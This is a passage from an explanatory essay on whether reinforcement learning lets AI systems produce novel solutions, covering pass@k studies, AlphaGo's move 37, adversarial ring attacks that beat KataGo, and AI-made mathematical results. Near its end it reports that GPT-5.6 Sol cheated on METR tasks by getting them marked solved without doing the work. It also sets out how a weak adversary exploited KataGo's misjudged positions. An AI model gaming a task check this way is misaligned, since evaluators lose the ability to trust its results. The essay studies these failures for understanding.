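Their claim that the RL-trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the base models is weaker. It relies partly on perplexity (e raised to the average surprisal per token), which they measured on only two problems. The average can also be low even when one decisive step is very surprising, as with the unheard-of business strategy.

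Later work on ordinary mathematics largely agrees with them. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before a short run of RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts each.

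### Why training sometimes sharpens and sometimes discovers

The update rule explains much of this. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of RL, the model writes a group of answers to a problem. Each answer's influence on the update is

(r − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer in the group is wrong, r and r̄ are both 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. The problems furthest beyond its reach are therefore the ones that teach it least.

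Reinforcement learning (RL) can reinforce a new behaviour only if it succeeds at least occasionally during training. With eight answers per group and a success chance of one in a thousand per answer, 10,000 groups should include about 80 with a success. With a chance of one in a million, the expected number is 0.08, and training will probably never produce one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold in the expected number of successful groups, found in a small artificial world where an agent had to learn to switch actions after its own failures. Below the threshold, RL reinforced old habits. Above it, the agent discovered the new behaviour and applied it across different rules. The experiment covered one kind of behaviour and one family of algorithms, so the threshold may not carry over to large language models.

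Success on one problem can also teach a model something that works on another, so it can learn to solve a problem on which all its earlier attempts failed. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) describes an image model that, before RL, put two objects in the requested spatial relation in 16% of its samples. On each of 31 prompts, all 32 of its attempts failed. After RL, it succeeded on those prompts 93% of the time. The training had strengthened a general ability to arrange objects, which the base model had shown only occasionally.

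Other experiments contradict a strict ceiling at the base model. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small language model with RL for much longer than usual, on a wide mix of tasks. They reported that it beat its base model across the range of attempt counts they tested, including on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used problems so hard that ordinary solutions tended not to fit within a 256-token limit. Full solutions to the hardest ones were practically out of the base model's reach even with 1,024 attempts, but the RL-trained model reliably found them within 16. *KARL* (2026) reports that, on tasks where a model acts over many steps, the best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of 16 by the base model, though 16 is far fewer attempts than the mathematics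 experiments allowed.

The effect of RL also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that sharpening occurs when a model has already trained on worked solutions to the same problems, leaving little to find through RL. RL directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that RL strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy chess puzzles, but on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

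Cai and colleagues found that developers can deliberately extend what a model can solve. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which a stronger model wrote worked solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the trained model's limit, before RL resumed. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. Here the new methods came from the stronger model. Yue and colleagues had also found that copying a stronger model's reasoning expands what a small model can solve.

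### Learning to combine skills

If new abilities are mostly combinations of old ones, it matters whether RL teaches a model to combine the ones it has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using invented functions on strings of letters so that they knew exactly what the model had seen. For example, f might reverse a string and g might shift each letter along the alphabet. The model first learned the functions separately through next-token prediction. RL on pairs of functions then taught it to compute pairs it had never seen, and chains of three or more. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

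Yuan and colleagues also found that RL on single functions improved those functions but did not teach the model to chain them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models that mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Training on problems that do require combination can produce large gains. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on mathematics problems chained in pairs also did better on chains of three. On these, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

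Here too, RL needs an occasional success. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A short warm-up on examples of composition raised accuracy to between 40% and 48%, and RL then reached 50% with one set of functions and 61% with another, using half as many tokens.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from a similar experiment. They taught a small model arithmetic with relabelled numbers, using some problems that are easiest to solve by working forwards from the start and others that are easiest to solve by working backwards from the result. Models that had learned only one method stalled at around 60% or 50% on harder problems during RL. Models that had learned both reached at least 95%, because RL taught them which method suited which problem. The researchers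 saw no new method emerge, and they regard longer chains of steps as an improvement of an existing method.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues count the ability to compute an unseen g(f(x)) as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues would count it as an old skill that the model now performs better. Neither group saw RL produce a method unrelated to anything the model had learned.

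The dispute also leaves open whether a model's answers are new to humanity, because these studies measured whether models could find answers that were already known. Even if sharpening were all that RL did, it could turn a base model that writes an unpublished algorithm once in a thousand attempts into one that writes it most of the time, and the algorithm would still be new to the world.

### Which sceptical predictions have held up

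Many sceptics hold that language models only interpolate, blending or retrieving what people have already written. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known label in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test reasoning that cannot be done from memory, argued that language models mostly fetch and reapply stored patterns.

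The prediction that models cannot use combinations missing from their training data has failed. *Skill-Mix* was early evidence against it, and the string experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which combinations the models had seen. Results on ARC also contradict it. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version. Chollet had already accepted in late 2024 that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could recombine what it knew while working on a puzzle. The claim that RL can never take a model past what its base model reaches in a practical number of attempts is also wrong as a general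 rule, although it describes many short training runs on mathematics quite well.

The sceptics have a stronger case on new kinds of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that RL-trained programming skills carried over to harder versions of a task and combined with one another, but success rates stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics. AI-made discoveries since then are a better test of what the strongest systems can do.

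*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, goes further and asserts that RL cannot invent mathematical concepts or proof techniques that were absent from the pretraining data. The claim is difficult to test because nobody can easily show that a web-scale collection of text lacks an idea. Even if the claim is true, it would do little to limit the clerk's model, whose algorithm may need only known techniques in an order that nobody has tried.

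## What superhuman game play shows

Researchers can check whether a move in Go is both new and good, because records of professional games go back decades and the rules determine who won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

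### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge. Go tradition discouraged playing there so early in the game, and commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying the move changed his view of the program: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

DeepMind had first trained a policy network on expert games to predict human moves. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind used games from self-play to train a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from any position. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, the policy network estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move, a surprisal of 9.2 nats. The board had about 325 empty points, so a person choosing one at random would have been roughly 30 times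 as likely to pick this point as the network estimated.

AlphaGo played the move anyway because it used these probabilities only to decide where to look first. Before each move, it simulated many continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each step of a simulation, the search followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here P(s, a) is the probability the human-move network gives to move a in position s, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, N(s, a) is the number of those that tried a, and c is a constant. Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that tried a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaGo estimated each result by combining the value network's prediction with a quick play-out of the rest of the game. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often.

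The human probability affects only the second term, which shrinks as the search tries a move more often. Suppose c is 5 and the most human-like move has P = 0.4 and an average result of 0.1. A rival move has P = 0.0001, and its Q counts as 0 until the search tries it. If all the other simulations go to the human-like move, the search first tries the rival after about 48,000 of them. If that try scores 0.2, the search keeps returning to the rival as long as its average stays well above 0.1. After roughly another 48,000 simulations, the rival is the most-tried move, so AlphaGo plays it. A technical blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, makes the same point, that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low human probability. The search also involved random sampling, so the same program might not have played the move every time.

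The board position before move 37 was almost certainly new as well, but new positions are common in Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* that 99% of the opening sequences in professional games had departed from every earlier game by move 21. The position was otherwise typical of the early stage of a game between two strong players, and AlphaGo's self-play had produced many such positions. So although the move was far from what people do, the value estimate behind it was probably not far from what AlphaGo had trained on.

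### How self-play trains a program on its own inventions

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used no human games at all. It taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from random play. A single network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result. Training repeats a loop:

1. The program searches from the current position, using p to choose which moves to simulate and v to judge where they lead.
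2. It plays a move, favouring those it simulated most often. The same network then plays the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. Each position in the game becomes a training example, stored with π, the share of simulations that went to each move, and z, the final result.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a). This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the search's preferences.
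5. The updated network plays the next games.

Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities π are usually a better guide than the network's probabilities p. If a move starts with a probability of 0.1% and the search gives it 30% of the simulations, training raises its probability, and the next search starts from the higher value. No step in this loop uses information about what people would play.

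One side always wins a game of Go, so self-play always produces a success to learn from, whereas RL on hard mathematics problems can stall when no attempt succeeds. As with DAgger, the learner trains on situations that its own choices create, so a strange new move soon becomes part of the training distribution.

But the program meets only positions that it and its near copies choose to enter. If the network overrates a certain kind of group, the side that owns the group doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. Neither side loses games because of the error, so training never corrects it. Offline RL leaves overrated actions uncorrected for a similar reason.

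### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free Go program, published in 2019, that learns through an AlphaZero-style loop and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's parameters.

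The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass and then ending the game while ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. In 250 of these games, KataGo's network put its own chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but the adversary won 98.8% of them. The adversary's network put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, so a neural network can judge such positions well if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because these games were very different from its self-play.

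The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found a better strategy. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal play, and KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge them. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

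This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of search), although about 128 visits are enough to make KataGo superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo did not find a saving move even with a billion visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

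By human standards, the adversary plays badly. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. A Go novice on the team beat the adversary, and it ranked at about novice level on a public server. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its method by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on that server without help from a computer. He won again after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same method to beat several other top Go programs.

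AlphaGo played move 37 in an ordinary kind of position, where people would almost never choose it, and won the game. KataGo lost when it faced positions unlike those in its self-play, though it mostly played conventional moves, claiming the centre of the board and ignoring threats in areas where it seemed strong. A model can therefore produce a novel output from a fairly familiar input, and it can also fail on an unfamiliar input while its outputs remain conventional. A filter that blocked every move with a human probability below one in a thousand would have blocked move 37, and it might have allowed many of KataGo's losing moves.

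The adversary also succeeds with novel outputs. Its moves look bizarre to a Go player, but it had trained on the positions they lead to.

### Why more familiarity did not fix KataGo

Training on ring positions should fix the weakness if unfamiliarity is its only cause. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from such positions, later raising this to a few tenths of a percent. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The table gives their results, starting with the original attack. They estimate that KataGo's training used slightly more compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack's share of that compute is 10% here instead of 14%.

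| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo after a year of training on ring positions | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years of training on ring positions | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 5% | 81% |
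| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. After each round of defence, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries but not the next one. The last adversary won with another ring, with a smaller group inside it than before.

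The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program.

Wu had suggested that KataGo was vulnerable because its convolutional network used a local rule to judge whether a group was safe, and that rule failed on large groups, much as convolutional image generators draw trousers with three legs. A transformer's attention is not confined to local patterns, so Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a vision transformer to top-human level. It also lost to ring attacks. The adversary's share of compute is large here because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one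 graphics processor), compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since playing an opponent with the same habits gives a program little incentive to explore.

The variations in these attacks look subtle to people, and capturing the small inner group before the ring falls defends against nearly all of the ring attacks. An amateur can do this almost every time. KataGo had trained on many rings, but its skill did not carry over smoothly from one kind to the next. Two situations that look almost the same to a person can therefore differ greatly for a network, which makes it hard to judge from the outside whether training covered a case.

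### What people learned from the machines

People can sometimes learn to understand moves that are new to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines it had considered. They then searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

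v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a weaker line. The vector points towards whatever the better line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the vectors failed one of two tests. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's move in other such positions. They used the latest version that agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than one in five of these moves, and this requirement removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second test, for novelty, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from top human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

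Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles, and all four improved. The sample was small, and practice with the puzzles may explain part of the gain. The grandmasters' comments also suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke traditional principles, so at least some of AlphaZero's novelty came from recombining known ideas.

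Shin and colleagues measured a broader effect in Go, using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

Before AlphaGo, new moves were worse than familiar ones by an average of 0.61 percentage points of winning chance, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points. Players memorizing the programs' moves cannot explain all of this. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and novelty still rose when the researchers treated 600,000 computer-generated moves as already played. The timing makes it likely that the programs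 caused the change, but the data cannot show that they did. KataGo is also an imperfect judge, but the ring positions that fool it are rare in professional games.

### Whether the lesson carries over to values

These results seem encouraging for AI alignment. AlphaGo still played to win even when its play became very unlike human play. One might hope that a language model's values would also stay the same when its plans become strange.

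The comparison fails because AlphaGo and chatbots get their goals from different sources. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, including games full of moves nobody has seen before, so self-play rewarded and penalized AlphaGo's new moves by the same standard as its ordinary ones. Schut and colleagues note that in chess, too, the final goal is the same in every position, and only the intermediate aims vary. A chatbot's values come largely from scores on the answers it wrote in post-training, and no rule extends those scores to a new kind of answer.

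Not all games provide this protection. In CoinRun, the training reward fitted two goals equally well, and the agent pursued the wrong one. Such confusion is unlikely in Go, because the final score measures only winning.

The rules also fix the set of legal moves, and none of those moves affects anyone outside the game. AlphaGo could not win by a method that Lee would have considered harmful, so its games don't test whether it would have avoided one. The clerk's packing algorithm, by contrast, can score very well on tightness while delaying a clinic's medicines.

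KataGo's defeats don't show a change of goal either. It passed because its network misjudged the position and estimated that it had won. That estimate was a learned stand-in for winning, accurate in self-play but badly wrong elsewhere. A chatbot's judgement that a plan is acceptable is also a learned estimate. The final count of the board exposes KataGo's errors, but a plan for a delivery company may have no comparable check.

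The comparison supports only modest worry. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited these weaknesses, and finding them took an opponent trained for the purpose. A model searching for its own highest-rated plan could find such errors without an opponent, but these games don't show how often that would happen.

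## What AI-made discoveries show

In Go, strange and ordinary moves are both judged by the final score. Some research fields have a comparable check, because a computer can run a new program or verify a new proof. The best-documented discoveries by AI systems come mostly from these fields. These discoveries are better evidence about the clerk's model than AlphaGo is, since language models produced them, often in response to a problem that had been public for decades.

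### Programs that a scorer can rank

In December 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a system called FunSearch in the journal *Nature*. A user supplies a program that scores answers, together with a simple program that solves the problem badly. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

1. It draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order from worse to better.
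2. A language model writes the next program in the series.
3. The scorer runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules of the problem.
4. If the program works, it goes into the database with its score, and later prompts can include it.

The search makes progress through the prompt, without updating the language model's parameters. The prompt gives the model a series of improving programs to continue, and the model occasionally writes a better one. The database keeps several separate populations of programs, so that an early success in one doesn't crowd out different approaches in the others.

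FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, that has no three points on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, and the largest previously known cap set had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Anyone can check this by computer. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

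The set was previously unknown, but the model played only a small part in making it. People had written the procedure that adds points one at a time, and FunSearch supplied only the rule for which point to try next, built from ordinary arithmetic. FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, a task close to the clerk's problem. These rules beat two standard ones on the researchers' tests.

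AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a similar loop with stronger models and can edit whole programs. One of its results concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). Volker Strassen's method of 1969 needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that needs 48. The saving compounds, because each entry of a matrix can itself be a matrix. For large n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as

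n^(log₄ 49) ≈ n^2.807 with Strassen's method, and n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792 with AlphaEvolve's.

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Its changes were of a kind that machine-learning engineers make every day, but they led to a method that nobody had found before. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

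In both results the scorer measured everything the user wanted. A cap set of 512 points, for example, can't harm anyone in a way the score misses. But if the clerk's scorer measured only tightness, the loop could keep an algorithm that delayed the clinic's medicines, then include that algorithm in later prompts as an example to improve on.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Companies announce their models' successes but seldom report how many problems the models failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose the problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark they wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked those he judged hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were still open. The resulting 68 conjectures were all open in August 2026. A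 model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup, and these raised the total to five:

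| Problem | What Astra established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can fit below any fixed fraction of 2^n, for some large n | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | If all the finite parts of a network are close enough to two-colourable, three colours suffice for the whole | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n whole numbers have at least about √n different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
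| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs for some forbidden pattern in networks | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which comes to about $44,000 per solved problem. That is cheap for a result worth publishing in a leading journal, but the evidence depends heavily on making many attempts and keeping those that pass.

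Problem 548 shows what one of these proofs looks like. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree on k points, a tree being a connected network without loops. Astra's proof counts pairs (π, j), where π is an ordering of all the points and the first point in it has a link to the jth. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and contributes one pair for each of its links, so a network with m links has exactly 2m(n − 1)! pairs. An argument by induction shows that there are at most

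C(T) + (k − 2)n!

such pairs, where C(T) counts those in which the first j points contain a copy of the tree T that starts at the first point. If the network contains no copy of T, then C(T) = 0 and 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than that must therefore contain T.

Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest techniques in the field, but the choice of what to count was new, and mathematicians had missed it for more than sixty years. This is an example of the "new proof by a standard method" from the earlier comparison, applied to a famous problem. Memorization cannot explain it, since no earlier proof existed, and Astra's four proofs of problem 126 appear to contain three distinct arguments.

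Adamczewski and Bloom are cautious about calling any of this a new idea. They note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. The proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research. The checker guarantees only that the proofs are correct.

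The benchmark is also much harder than the Erdős problems that AI was first reported to have solved. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding overlooked answers that were already in the literature. Progress on Bloom's harder set has still been quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

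### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B the motion always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

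OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave the problem's statements to separate groups of agents. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. OpenAI's staff showed the agents an earlier solution, also by agents, to the corresponding problem for fluids without viscosity (internal friction), and passed the most useful insights between groups. The agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. The proof establishes statements C and D, showing that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

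Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the proof's strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers to produce a singularity, a point of infinite speed. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the official problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The proof is therefore probably best described as a new and difficult step within a strategy that people had published a few years earlier.

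A second dispute is about the model's training data. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot check this, so they cannot say exactly how far the proof was from the training distribution.

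Lean has accepted the proof, but the institute has not yet offered anyone the prize, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian radio, that the rules require publication in a refereed journal and then two years of scrutiny. Some experts feel that the real question remains open. According to Scientific American, the problem as written is solved, but many had in mind a fluid with no outside force, and the method may not extend to that case. The agents did what OpenAI had asked, since statement C allows a force, but a solution can meet a request as written without giving the people who cared about the problem what they wanted.

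In November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported another AI-assisted claim about the equations, which nobody outside the team making it had yet checked. On 20 November, Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had worked out with Anthropic's AI. Port reports that independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that checks formal proofs, have confirmed it. Alpöge says he supplied the initial strategy and the AI later contributed several surprising steps that turned out to be crucial. His account is stronger evidence that the AI produced new ideas than the proof alone would be, but it depends on his memory alone of who thought of what.

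### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, most of them from one fixed procedure. It also reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The ratio of roughly one family for every eleven problems isn't a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

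The quality of the checking varies. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish its prompts and that the independent panel of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

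Nobody can yet say how many of the 372 families contain a new idea, and an earlier release gives some reason for caution. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. The proofs may still be correct and the theorems new, but a missing citation makes a recombination of known ideas look like invention, and only a specialist is likely to notice.

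### The enzyme system

No proof checker can verify a discovery in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. *The New York Times* then published the account of a Copenhagen group, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, much of what was new was already in the prompt, which contained years of specialist work. Because p(y | x) depends on the prompt x, the answer can be unlike anything in the training data even if the model contributed little. The model's contribution is easier to identify in the mathematical cases, where Epoch AI's agents started from a public conjecture and a stored library of papers dated no later than 2022. Crediting Claude with a new idea would require comparing its answer with exactly what the group had told it, and laboratory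 experiments would still have to confirm the biology. The present evidence supports saying that Claude helped to discover the result, but not that it made the discovery alone.

### How the agents behaved on unsolved work

Correct proofs reveal little about how a system behaves when success is less precisely defined. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, while in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less precisely defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one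 of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

Two cases are too few to establish a general rate, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The agents managed the parts of the work where code either runs or fails, and fell short on parts that required judging whether a finding was worthwhile.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On some tasks the model cheated by getting the task marked as solved without doing the required work. The estimate is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts those runs.

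The gap is so wide because the time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%. Suppose that on the longest tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is shorter than those tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than any task in the test, so it has to be estimated by extending a curve past the data. METR did not regard the figures as robust, but they show that cheating was common enough to change the measured horizon by a factor of more than 20.

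### Difficulty, weak checking and novelty

It is tempting to blame such behaviour on novelty, since research takes a model away from what it trained on. But unsolved problems also tend to be hard, and their answers are often difficult to check. Each of these could cause misbehaviour by itself:

- **Difficulty.** The model cannot find an honest solution and turns to a dishonest one. Cheating should then become more frequent as the honest success rate falls, even on familiar kinds of task.
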